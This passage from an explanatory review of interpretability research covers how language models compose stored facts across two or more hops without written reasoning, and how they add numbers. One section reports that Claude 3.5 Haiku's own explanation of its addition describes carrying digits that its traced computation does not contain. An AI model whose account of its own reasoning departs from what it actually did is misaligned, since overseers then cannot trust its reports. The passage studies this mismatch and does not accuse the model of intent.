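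GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 7.6 per cent of these questions correctly without written steps and 92.8 per cent with a chain of thought. The direct figure depended greatly on the bridge entity. It was 84.5 per cent when the bridge was a country and 5.7 per cent when it was a year. As 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge, the overall result is mostly about years. The set has only 166 questions with a country as the bridge, so the high figure rests on a small sample. (The next section covers more recent models.)

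On a comparable set of questions without these controls, models scored about three times as high on average. An older test set would have been even less suitable, because the subject and answer occurred together in a public training corpus for 85 per cent of its questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better when the bridge entity is a country because they more often learn facts about countries together or in combination. Using Patchscopes, they also found that Mistral 7B represented the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

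OLMo 7B's training data is public, so researchers could follow individual questions through training. They found 13 questions that the model answered correctly at some point, although the subject and answer had never appeared together in its training text. In 12 cases, the model learned the two single facts before it began to answer the combined question. Two-hop reasoning should produce this pattern, but the sample is tiny.

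Another way to exclude shortcuts is to teach a model invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of 693 such triplets, the training data included the two-hop question as well as the single facts, so that the models could learn to combine them. The test used the other 243 triplets.

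The models recalled the individual facts and could combine them in a chain of thought, but when they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers could measure the probability of any answer, and the right city was not even slightly more likely than one taken at random from another test question.

Balesni and colleagues tried to correct this in two ways. They first trained Llama 3 8B so that only its lower layers learned the first facts and only its middle layers learned the second, which puts the facts in the right order for two lookups. This didn't help. They also point out that if facts were stored in random layers and order were the only problem, the model should have answered about half of the questions correctly without this change. They then added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge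 entity in layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

The result was different when only the first fact was invented. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model already knew from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 such sets of facts, it answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions directly, although it knew more than 99 per cent of the first facts and about 65 per cent of the second facts.

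No training text connects this invented person with Odersky, so Balesni and colleagues regard the result as definitive evidence of two-hop reasoning. In another example, the same person was born in Finland, and the surname Virtanen, which is common there, could let the model guess the bridge entity. The surname can't explain the answers about Scala, though, and the general conclusion seems right. The success rate is still low for facts that the model knows.

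The model also answered questions that combined two invented facts better than chance when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. This is weaker evidence for two lookups, because the model can learn a direct link between Russ and Showing if a document mentions both, and attention can find facts in the prompt without any recall from the weights.

### Why known facts fail to compose

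Balesni and colleagues suspect the problem is that a model may represent the bridge entity differently as an output than as an input. The model learns to produce Hay as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but it receives Hay as an input when it learns where Hay was born. Nothing in this training requires the two representations to match. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't explain why a model can combine one invented fact with one natural fact.

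In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for both results. They trained an eight-layer transformer on the same kind of invented world that Wang and colleagues used, but tested the two hops separately. In the table below, "combined" facts appeared in two-hop training questions, while "isolated" facts appeared only on their own.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
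|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | Reaches 100 per cent |
| Isolated | Combined | Improves later in training |
| Combined | Isolated | Stays near chance |
| Isolated | Isolated | Stays near chance |

The model could recall all of the facts, so its failures depended only on how it had learned the second fact. The fine-tuning results fit the same pattern. The second fact is new and isolated in the Russ and Hay example, while only the first is new in the Nadia and Scala example, and the model may well have used facts about Scala as second hops during pretraining. Balesni and colleagues don't draw this connection, but it would explain why the model succeeded only on the mixed questions.

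Zhang and colleagues examined the bridge entity to see why an isolated first fact does so little harm. As in the earlier small models, the entity's representation formed by layer 5 at the token for the first relation. They replaced this vector with one for the same entity from a different fact, much like replacing the vector for Texas computed from Dallas with the one computed from Houston. Early in training, this usually spoiled the answer. Later, the model answered correctly with vectors from combined facts, and later still with vectors from isolated ones. Each improvement coincided with better accuracy on the matching type of two-hop question. The model thus seems to learn to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it.

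The second hop has a different problem. When the model learns "Texas, capital → Austin" as a single fact, the lower layers can look up Austin by themselves, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. The upper layers therefore don't learn to look up the capital from a representation of Texas. A two-hop question requires them to do this, because Texas becomes available only after the lower layers have run. They learn this kind of lookup only for facts that serve as second hops in training, which explains why Wang and colleagues found that the upper layers lacked a copy of the isolated facts.

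As evidence, Zhang and colleagues report that a linear map predicted the final vector from the layer 5 vector almost perfectly for single facts, but less well for two-hop questions. This shows that the upper layers do little on single facts. It reveals little about the failures, because layer 5 doesn't yet contain the answer to a two-hop question, and that alone would make the map less accurate.

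A further training experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, and gave them the entity and the relation as internal vectors rather than tokens. This substantially improved accuracy on both types of question the model had failed, even though the extra training included no two-hop questions. The model needed training on these facts in the form they take halfway through a forward pass.

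They also trained a looped model, in which the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four. The same layers therefore process the input twice, so a fact learned for the first hop is also available for the second. When the second fact was isolated, accuracy rose to 97 per cent if the first fact was combined and to 84 per cent if it was also isolated. A looped model based on Llama's design reached 83 and 54 per cent in the same two cases. On facts in ordinary language from Wikidata, both designs scored between 62 and 79 per cent on these questions.

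Looping also changed how the models represented the bridge entity. In the standard model, an entity's vector in layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero to its vector in layer 1 when the entity was part of the input. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81. Balesni and colleagues had thought this match between output and input was missing. Its absence may also explain why placing the second facts in higher layers didn't help in their experiment, since those layers had learned the facts from written names and not from the result of an earlier lookup. A chain of thought avoids the problem by turning the bridge entity into an input token.

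Zhang and colleagues call their explanation complete, which is too strong for large pretrained models. Back-patching is much like one pass through such a loop, and it recovered many answers in models not trained to loop, so the late and early representations in those models must be at least partly compatible. Large models are also trained on popular facts in many combinations, which leaves far fewer of their facts isolated. A mismatch between layers is a well-supported cause of failure in small transformers and a plausible one in large models. Large models may also fail because the bridge entity forms too late.

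The evidence supports the pipeline claims that dependent steps run in a fixed order and that a model can pass on an explicit intermediate answer. It counts against the idea that retrieval is a single stage with its own range of layers, because there is a direct route from Dallas to Austin and because a second copy of facts is needed in the upper layers.

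## Chains of three or more facts

Two-hop questions have only one bridge entity, so they provide little evidence of how a language model handles a sequence of lookups. Longer chains are a harder test. To name the capital of the state where a certain novel's author was born, a model that works hop by hop has to find the author, then the birthplace, then the state, and each should become decodable in a higher layer than the one before. Small transformers trained on artificial chains follow this order. But in a pretrained model answering natural questions, the final answer sometimes becomes decodable before the first bridge entity.

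### Models trained on artificial chains

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models from random weights, using the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. The training text contained invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". In the larger of two datasets, 500 people form five groups of 100, and 20 relations link each person to randomly chosen people in the next group. An example of a two-hop question is "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" The training data included all the individual facts and a sample of the questions. The researchers then tested the models on other questions, which they had to answer in one token.

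The models learned chains of up to four hops, but the number of training questions they needed rose steeply:

| Chain | Training questions | Possible questions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 20,000 | 40,000 | 99.9% |
| 3 hops | 200,000 | 800,000 | 94.6% |
| 4 hops | 2,000,000 | 16,000,000 | 100% |

With half as many training questions, accuracy was only 4.9 per cent on three hops and 6.3 per cent on four. Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. Three chain lengths are few for establishing exponential growth, and they tried only 20,000 questions for two hops, so two hops may need fewer. But the same steep growth appeared in a pretrained GPT-2 and in models of up to 770 million parameters.

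The likely cause is the number of possible combinations of relations, which increases 20-fold with each hop. When the researchers allowed only one relation for the first hop and one for the second, the model learned four-hop questions from the smallest training set. This test doesn't completely isolate the cause, because each starting person then always leads to the same person two hops later. The model could memorise that link and treat the question as a three-hop one.

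The order of training also mattered. A model trained on two-hop, then three-hop, then four-hop questions needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped much less.

To see how the model answered four-hop questions, Yao and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer and token position. Only the last position before the answer contained information about all four entities (the three bridge entities and the answer). They then used activation patching to find out when each entity mattered.

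Suppose that one question runs from Jennifer through Robert, Ann and Paul to Lee, and another follows the same chain except that Ben replaces Ann. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. If the model hasn't looked up Paul by that layer, it should apply the next relation to Ben and probably answer incorrectly. If it has already reached Paul, it should still answer Lee.

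Changing the first entity had the strongest effect in layer 1 and little effect in deeper layers. Changing the second entity mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities mattered in deeper layers. This is good evidence that the model used the entities in order, and not only that a probe could decode them in order. The patch doesn't perfectly isolate the entity, because two chains that diverge and then rejoin must also differ in at least one relation, and the copied vector may carry some of that difference.

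Looped models, which run the same block of layers several times, show the same order on longer chains. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied a model that runs a four-layer block six times and recalls every fact from its weights. On ten-hop chains, they replaced part of the vector at a single token, changing only the part that their probes associated with the current entity. They took the replacement from a chain that had reached a different entity but had the same relations left to follow.

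After this replacement in any of loops 2 to 5, the model gave the answer implied by the new entity in 79 to 97 per cent of cases. Replacing an equally large part of the vector in random directions produced that answer 68 to 82 percentage points less often. When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same entity by another path, the model still gave the original answer in more than 99.5 per cent of cases. Zhang and colleagues had already found that bridge entities become interchangeable in this way on two-hop questions.

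One more pass through the four layers usually changed the next two entities in the chain, and sometimes the third. A hop therefore took less than two layers, although an ordinary transformer, which can't reuse its layers, may need more.

### How many layers a chain needs

Yao and colleagues also trained shallower models on their smaller dataset. Accuracy on new questions, in per cent, was:

| Chain | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
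|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 hops | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 hops | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

To exceed 90 per cent, the models needed about one more layer for each additional hop. Yao and colleagues support this with a theorem. In their questions, the starting person comes after all the relations, so the last few tokens receive information about the relations only through attention. With *L* layers, *H* heads per layer, *d* dimensions and *p* bits per number, attention can deliver at most 4*LpdH* bits to those tokens. In the worst case, specifying the combined effect of *k* relations takes more than *k*/2 bits, so

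*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*).

The proof assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the starting person. Even if that holds, the bound is far too loose to explain the results. For the experiment's GPT-2 design, at 16 bits per number, 8*pdH* is about 1.2 million. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a single layer could handle any chain of fewer than a million hops, so the real evidence comes from the experiment.

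When the facts are in the prompt, a transformer can follow a chain of them using far fewer layers than the chain has hops. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a lookup task on strings of letters such as "baebcabebdea". One hop means finding the previous occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter after it. From the final "a", the first hop leads to a "b", and the second hop leads from that "b" to "c".

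The shortcut is to let all positions work at once. Each position first finds where one hop leads from there. In the next layer, it reads the result stored at that destination, which tells it where two hops lead. The layer after that gives four hops, then eight and so on. Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer can complete *k* hops with

*L* = ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Sixteen hops need only six layers.

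Small transformers learned to do this from examples. Those with four layers did well on up to four hops, those with five on up to eight, and those with six on up to 16, the longest chain tested. Sanford and colleagues also prove that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log *k*. This lower bound applies only to fairly narrow transformers and depends on a widely believed conjecture about parallel computation. It describes growth for large *k* and sets no sharp limit for a particular model. Consistent with this, *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) points out that the trained transformers kept some accuracy on chains beyond the doubling range.

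Doubling works because every intermediate letter is already in the prompt, so the model can prepare the next step at that letter's position. A question about Dallas doesn't mention Texas, so the model has no position where it can look up the capital of Texas in advance. It could combine the relations first, for example into "capital of the state containing", but the patching results suggest that Yao and colleagues' models didn't. Their depth results alone would not settle this, because the models needed three, four and five layers to reach 90 per cent accuracy on two, three and four hops, which is close to the three, three and four layers that Sanford and colleagues' formula gives.

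### When the answer appears first

Liu and colleagues tested the order in which entities become decodable in GPT-J-6B (2021) and Llama 3 8B (2024). They used questions with up to four hops from the MQuAKE dataset, keeping those for which a model gave the right answer and also recalled each individual fact. They used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity could be decoded, both at the last token of the subject and at the last token of the question.

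If models work hop by hop, the first bridge entity should appear at the subject before the final answer appears at the end of the question. The average earliest layers were:

| Model | Hops | Questions | First bridge entity, at subject | Final answer, at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
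| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

The order is reversed only for four-hop questions in Llama 3, and by less than 1.5 layers. Liu and colleagues call this reversal layer-order inversion. When they filtered out Patchscopes outputs that bore little resemblance to the question, the gap shrank to 0.8 layers with one filter and 0.2 with another.

The averages for the bridge entity and the answer may come from partly different questions, so comparisons within single questions are more informative. Liu and colleagues made these comparisons for Llama 3, using the questions for which Patchscopes found both entities. The answer appeared before the first bridge entity in 37 per cent of 258 two-hop questions, 46 per cent of 185 three-hop questions and 70 per cent of 116 four-hop questions. The share clearly rises with the number of hops, although the samples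 are small. The two-hop figure contradicts their statement that two-hop questions show no inversion, which is true only of the averages.

They explain the inversion with their account of broad recall in shallow layers and selective extraction in deeper ones. Recall happens at later tokens as well as at the subject, and the words of the question make some facts more likely to come up than others. The model can reach the answer along several routes at once, so that roughly

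*P*(answer) = *P*(chain) · *P*(answer | chain) + *P*(direct) · *P*(answer | direct) + other routes.

On this view, the hop-by-hop chain is often the most probable route, but the model may also recall the answer directly. Liu and colleagues compare direct recall to intuition and acknowledge that this part of the account is still a hypothesis.

### Recall, association or noise

Decoding an answer from layer 4 does not prove that the model has worked it out by then. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce random text from shallow layers, which often mentions common entities such as countries and cities. Recording the earliest layer where the answer appears makes the problem worse, because a single accidental match is enough. If each of the first ten layers had a 5 per cent chance of producing the right name by accident, about 40 per cent of questions would have at least one accidental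 match in those layers.

An early answer could also reflect a loose association. If a question ends by asking for a continent, "Europe" is a good guess before the model has identified any entity in the chain. The filters don't solve this, because a guess of the right type also resembles the question. A better control would count how often Patchscopes names an equally common wrong answer of the same type.

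*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises a more general doubt about such readouts. It reports that descriptions of activations, including those from Patchscopes, sometimes contain only information that a model could have inferred from the original input.

Liu and colleagues also added noise to the subject's embedding, saved the resulting activations, and copied them one at a time into a clean run to measure how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting shallow activations at the last few tokens had a larger effect than corrupting those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the effect at the last tokens was much weaker than at the subject.

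These results establish that GPT-J uses subject information that reaches the end of the question early, but not that this information is the answer, because the noise disturbs everything that depends on the subject. The two models taken together also fit the account poorly. Early activations at the end of the question matter most in GPT-J, whose four-hop averages show no inversion, and matter little in Llama 3, whose averages do show it. The interventions therefore don't establish that Llama 3 uses the early answers that Patchscopes finds. The evidence for the extraction step is better, since disturbing deep attention at the last token had a clear effect that grew with the number of hops.

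A more direct test would be to replace the first bridge entity in Llama 3 with another, as Massoli and colleagues did in their looped model, and check whether the answer changes to match. If it changed, the early answer would be a by-product or at most a weak influence. If the answer stayed the same, the model would have bypassed the bridge entity.

The results from trained models and natural questions can both be right. Yao and colleagues' random links remove most useful associations, and their training rewards a general routine that works for every combination of relations. Ordinary text rarely contains thousands of questions with the same four-hop structure, but it mentions related people, places and countries together. A pretrained model may therefore have a weaker routine for long chains and more shortcuts. The trained models show that a transformer can learn the general routine, but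 the two pretrained models tested on MQuAKE questions may use shortcuts when they are available.

### Three-hop questions in larger models

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested much larger models on questions that combine facts they already know, and required them to answer at once. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 per cent. Filler tokens after the question raised all four scores, so they overstate how well the models do when the answer directly follows the question.

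Accuracy on three hops is close to the square of accuracy on two, which would be 36 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and about 10 per cent for Opus 4. We would expect this if each additional hop were a separate step with the same chance of success. With only two models, this is only suggestive, and we can't infer the order of events inside a network from accuracy.

The scores are a reason to be cautious about MQuAKE. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 41 per cent of the four-hop MQuAKE questions for which it knew all four facts. This small model is unlikely to chain four facts more reliably than Opus 4 chains three. The question sets and prompts differ, but a likely explanation is that many MQuAKE answers are easy to guess or reach by association.

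Newer models may do better. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 98.5 per cent of the multiplication problems without filler tokens, although multiplication doesn't measure how well a model chains facts.

Results from the trained models support the pipeline account's claims that dependent steps run in a fixed order and pass on explicit intermediate answers. Layer-order inversion is weak evidence against a fixed order in pretrained models, because it may reflect shortcuts or a noisy readout.

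## Adding two numbers

Adding two numbers takes several steps, but unlike the lookups in a chain of facts, some of them can run in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95 and found two such parallel paths. Other researchers have described addition in open models as a rotation, like that of a clock hand, or as the combined output of many simple rules. It is unclear whether these accounts conflict or describe the same computation in different ways.

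### Two paths to 95

One path in the attribution graph estimates the size of the sum. Features that respond to the approximate size of an operand (one of the numbers being added), such as one near 57, activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feature activates another for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call the middle step of each path a lookup table feature because it links a pair of inputs to a property of their sum, much as people memorise 6 + 9 = 15.

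Neither path alone determines the answer. A sum near 92 could be 91 or 94, and a sum ending in 5 could be 85 or 105. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so the estimate only has to be within about 5 of the true sum. The rough path uses the approximate size of both whole numbers, so its estimate already includes what the ones digits contribute, and the model doesn't need a separate carrying step. Adding just the tens digits, 3 and 5, would give 80 and leave open whether the answer is 85 or 95.

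Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs the lookup step at all. A feature at the "=" token adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is positive. Suppose that one feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, because both make 5. If *f*(*a*, *b*) is the total for operands *a* and *b*, and each operand contributes separately, then

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4).

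Both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. A feature that detects only sums of 5 therefore needs an intermediate step between it and the operands.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of some features' activity. Reversing the feature for numbers ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the operands' approximate sizes had the opposite effect on the two paths. This is good evidence that the paths are separate. The wrong answers are harder to interpret, because negative activity is outside a feature's normal range and because reversing the feature for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, when the same logic predicts 92.

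A swap in text that contains no sum is more convincing. The feature for the endings 6 and 9 is also active, for example, when the model has to complete a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. The volume number ends in 6, and 1959, the year before the journal was founded, ends in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, as it should if it uses the feature to find the last digit. The model thus reuses the same step in very different texts, and also in calculations such as (4 + 5) × 3, where the sum is only an intermediate answer.

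### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had arrived at 95. Its reply described adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as before.

The explanation is partly right, because the model does look up 6 + 9. But the graph has no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens digits. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through whatever weight changes made its sums more accurate. Nothing in this process makes the explanation match the computation. Some of what the model computed at earlier tokens may still be available when it writes its explanation, but it can imitate a textbook explanation without using that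 information.

A correct and fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence of how a model reached its answer. The model described a valid method for adding 36 and 59 but apparently used a different one. This mismatch doesn't mean the model was trying to mislead anyone. The evidence comes from a single exchange, and the graph omits part of the computation, so the model might do some carrying that the graph doesn't show.

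### Numbers on a helix

The attribution graph shows which features are active, but not how a model arranges numbers in activation space. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied this arrangement in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of the sums correctly, respectively.

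They first looked for repeating patterns in GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer. Some parts of the vector repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and another part grew steadily with the number. They combined these patterns, along with one that repeats every 100 numbers, in one formula:

helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)], with one cosine and one sine for each *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

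where *C* is a matrix that they fitted to the model's activations. The first entry is the linear part. Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle, which takes *T* steps to go round. A line and one circle make an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase on which 6, 16 and 26 are directly above one another. The full formula has four circles and one line.

One can add numbers on a circle by adding their angles, like turning a clock hand by one amount and then by another. With a period of 10, each step of 1 is 36 degrees. The number 36 is at 36 × 36 = 1,296 degrees, which is three full turns plus 216 degrees. The number 59 is at 324 degrees after subtracting its full turns. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. No carrying is needed because the angle wraps around after a full turn.

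The model has coordinates instead of angles, so it would need something like the formula

cos(216° + 324°) = cos 216° · cos 324° − sin 216° · sin 324° ≈ (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) ≈ −1.

The matching formula for the sine gives 0, and the point (−1, 0) is again the position of 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers.

With a period of 100, the same method gives 342 degrees, the position of 95. That circle alone could identify any sum below 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. Circles with shorter periods keep neighbouring numbers further apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark think models use circles for this reason. When they added numbers along the best-fitting straight line through GPT-J's representations, they got fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100 right,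 while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent right.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they patched the first number's vector, using either the actual vector from a sum with a different first number or an approximation of it. At the best layer, the score of that other sum's answer rose by the following amounts:

| Replacement vector | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| Actual vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
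| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine main directions of variation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix achieved 86 per cent of the effect of the actual vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't just due to the formula being flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix's dimensions did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine main directions, which suggests that representations of numbers have structure the helix doesn't capture.

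In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the answer's score. Just 20 of the 448 heads produce 84 per cent of the effect of all heads, and 11 MLPs produce 95 per cent of the effect of all MLPs.

More than 70 per cent of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10, so the last digit is right but the overall magnitude is wrong. One would also expect this error from two paths like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A failure to carry could produce it too, but answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the ones digits added up to 10 or more.

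The main gap is how the MLPs do the addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that MLPs receive the helices for two numbers and produce one for their sum, but they could not find the multiplication of cosines and sines inside the MLPs. The helix for the sum also has a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. They suspect that this model uses other methods as well. Models that split numbers into single digits, such as Gemma 2 9B, must need extra steps to combine the digits.

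### Many neurons with simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, started from individual neurons. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B on all four basic operations, with operands up to 300. In Llama 3 8B, they kept the MLPs and a small set of attention heads, replaced everything else with averages, and preserved 96 per cent of normal performance. In the second half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to compute the answers.

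They then plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of operands, and many plots showed a simple pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when an operand is even, when a number contains certain digits, or when both operands are equal.

On the problem 226 − 68, the neuron in layer 24 raises the scores of 31 possible answers. A neuron for results ending in 8 would raise the scores of only three of these, 158, 168 and 178, and a neuron for results between 130 and 160 would raise only 158 among those three. The answer 158 gets the highest total because all three neurons raise its score, much as Italy did in the Colosseum example. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, which they distinguish from both a general algorithm and memorisation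 of whole problems.

An automatic test matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one such rule, but the threshold for a match was low. A neuron qualified if the prompts that activated it most overlapped by at least 60 per cent with those the rule covers. Half of all prompts have an even first operand, so an unrelated neuron would overlap by about 50 per cent with a rule covering those prompts.

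The interventions are stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all neurons with a given rule, accuracy on the prompts covered by that rule fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other prompts. We would expect a partial drop if several rules vote on the answer. In a second test, switching off neurons from several rules that covered the same prompt reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero even at the earliest stage of training at which the model could do arithmetic well, so the rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

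The account explains mistakes less well. Llama 3 8B had more neurons with matching rules on problems it got wrong than on problems it got right, although together these neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer. The researchers defined the rules from patterns they could recognise, and they acknowledge that the model's own categories may be different. Their results, like the helix results, come from models that read each number as a single token.

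### Where the operands meet

Later work also found that models combine the operands late and at the last token. *All for One* (2025) tested this on a range of mental arithmetic tasks. It prevented the first layers from doing any computation specific to the problem and let the last token receive information from the other tokens only in a few middle layers. After that, the last token had to finish the calculation alone. Accuracy remained high, so these models don't need the early layers to combine the numbers. This fits the order of steps in GPT-J and the results for Llama 3 8B, where Nikankin and colleagues could decode the answer accurately only at the last position and only from about the middle of the network onward.

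It is less clear what reaches the last token. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) decoded the attention output there and found operands as the top-ranked token in 45 to 49 per cent of problems, but usually only one of the two. Operands never appeared among the top tokens after an MLP. Since the sum depends on both numbers, the other operand is presumably there in a less direct form. It might be encoded as a position on a helix, which need not resemble the output vector for that number.

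In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a much simpler network, a one-layer transformer, only to add multi-digit whole numbers. It also processed the digits in parallel streams, used different methods for different digit positions, and began its calculations late.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The clock and the simple rules could describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(2π(*s* − 5)/10), where *s* is the sum. The input is 1 for sums ending in 5, 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and 0.31 or less for all others. If the neuron is active only when its input is above 0.9, it follows the rule "the sum ends in 5". A similar neuron with a period of 100 would appear to follow a rule about a range of sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark found such waves in the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons. Replacing those inputs with fitted waves preserved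 about 75 per cent of the neurons' performance.

Ameisen and colleagues see both accounts in their results. Their features are high- and low-precision rules like those Nikankin and colleagues describe, and they resemble the calculations with different periods in the Clock algorithm. The match with the Clock algorithm is incomplete because some important features respond to numbers that start with particular digits, and the four periods don't capture this.

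The accounts differ more on whether there is an explicit intermediate answer, though less than they first appear to. In the Clock algorithm, middle layers represent the whole sum and later layers convert it into a token. In the bag of heuristics, the rules have no set order, and many neurons support possible answers directly. However, Nikankin and colleagues found that neurons that respond to only one operand often write information for later neurons to use, so order must matter to some extent. A helix for the sum could also emerge from many separate neurons that each write a repeating pattern, even if none of them carries out a step of the Clock algorithm. The best current interpretation is that the two accounts largely overlap in GPT-J, and that other models may use a different mix.

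### When several explanations fit

The usual tests might not identify the right account even if there were only one. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

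They tried two strategies for finding out how the network computes XOR. In the first, they looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, then interpreted the neurons in each part. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each. In the second, they started with a possible algorithm and looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate values when intervened on. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations from the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000.

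To study addition, Nikankin and colleagues first found the important components and then interpreted them, while Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a formula and an algorithm and then looked for them in the model. Both got good results on GPT-J, but the XOR experiment shows that a good fit doesn't rule out other explanations.

The count of 85 parts probably overstates the problem, because the intact network may not rely on every part that can compute XOR on its own. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, since they passed a test based on interventions. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears in the larger models.

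They also note that having several explanations may be harmless if each correctly predicts what an intervention will do. Such predictions are enough for someone who only wants to change a model's answers. Having several explanations matters more to someone looking for intermediate answers, because one valid explanation may include a representation of the whole sum and another may not.

These results support the pipeline claim that dependent steps run in order, since the operands reach the last token before the model combines them. They are evidence against a single sequence of stages ending in a separate filter, because the model computes the answer's size and last digit in parallel, and the two results together determine the answer.

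## Selecting among candidates and holding back answers

In single-fact recall and in addition, the model can reach the right answer just by picking the candidate with the most support. A filter would hold back a strongly supported candidate that shouldn't be the answer, such as a city the model has already listed. Researchers have looked for filters in tasks that require this kind of exclusion.

### Listing answers without repeating one

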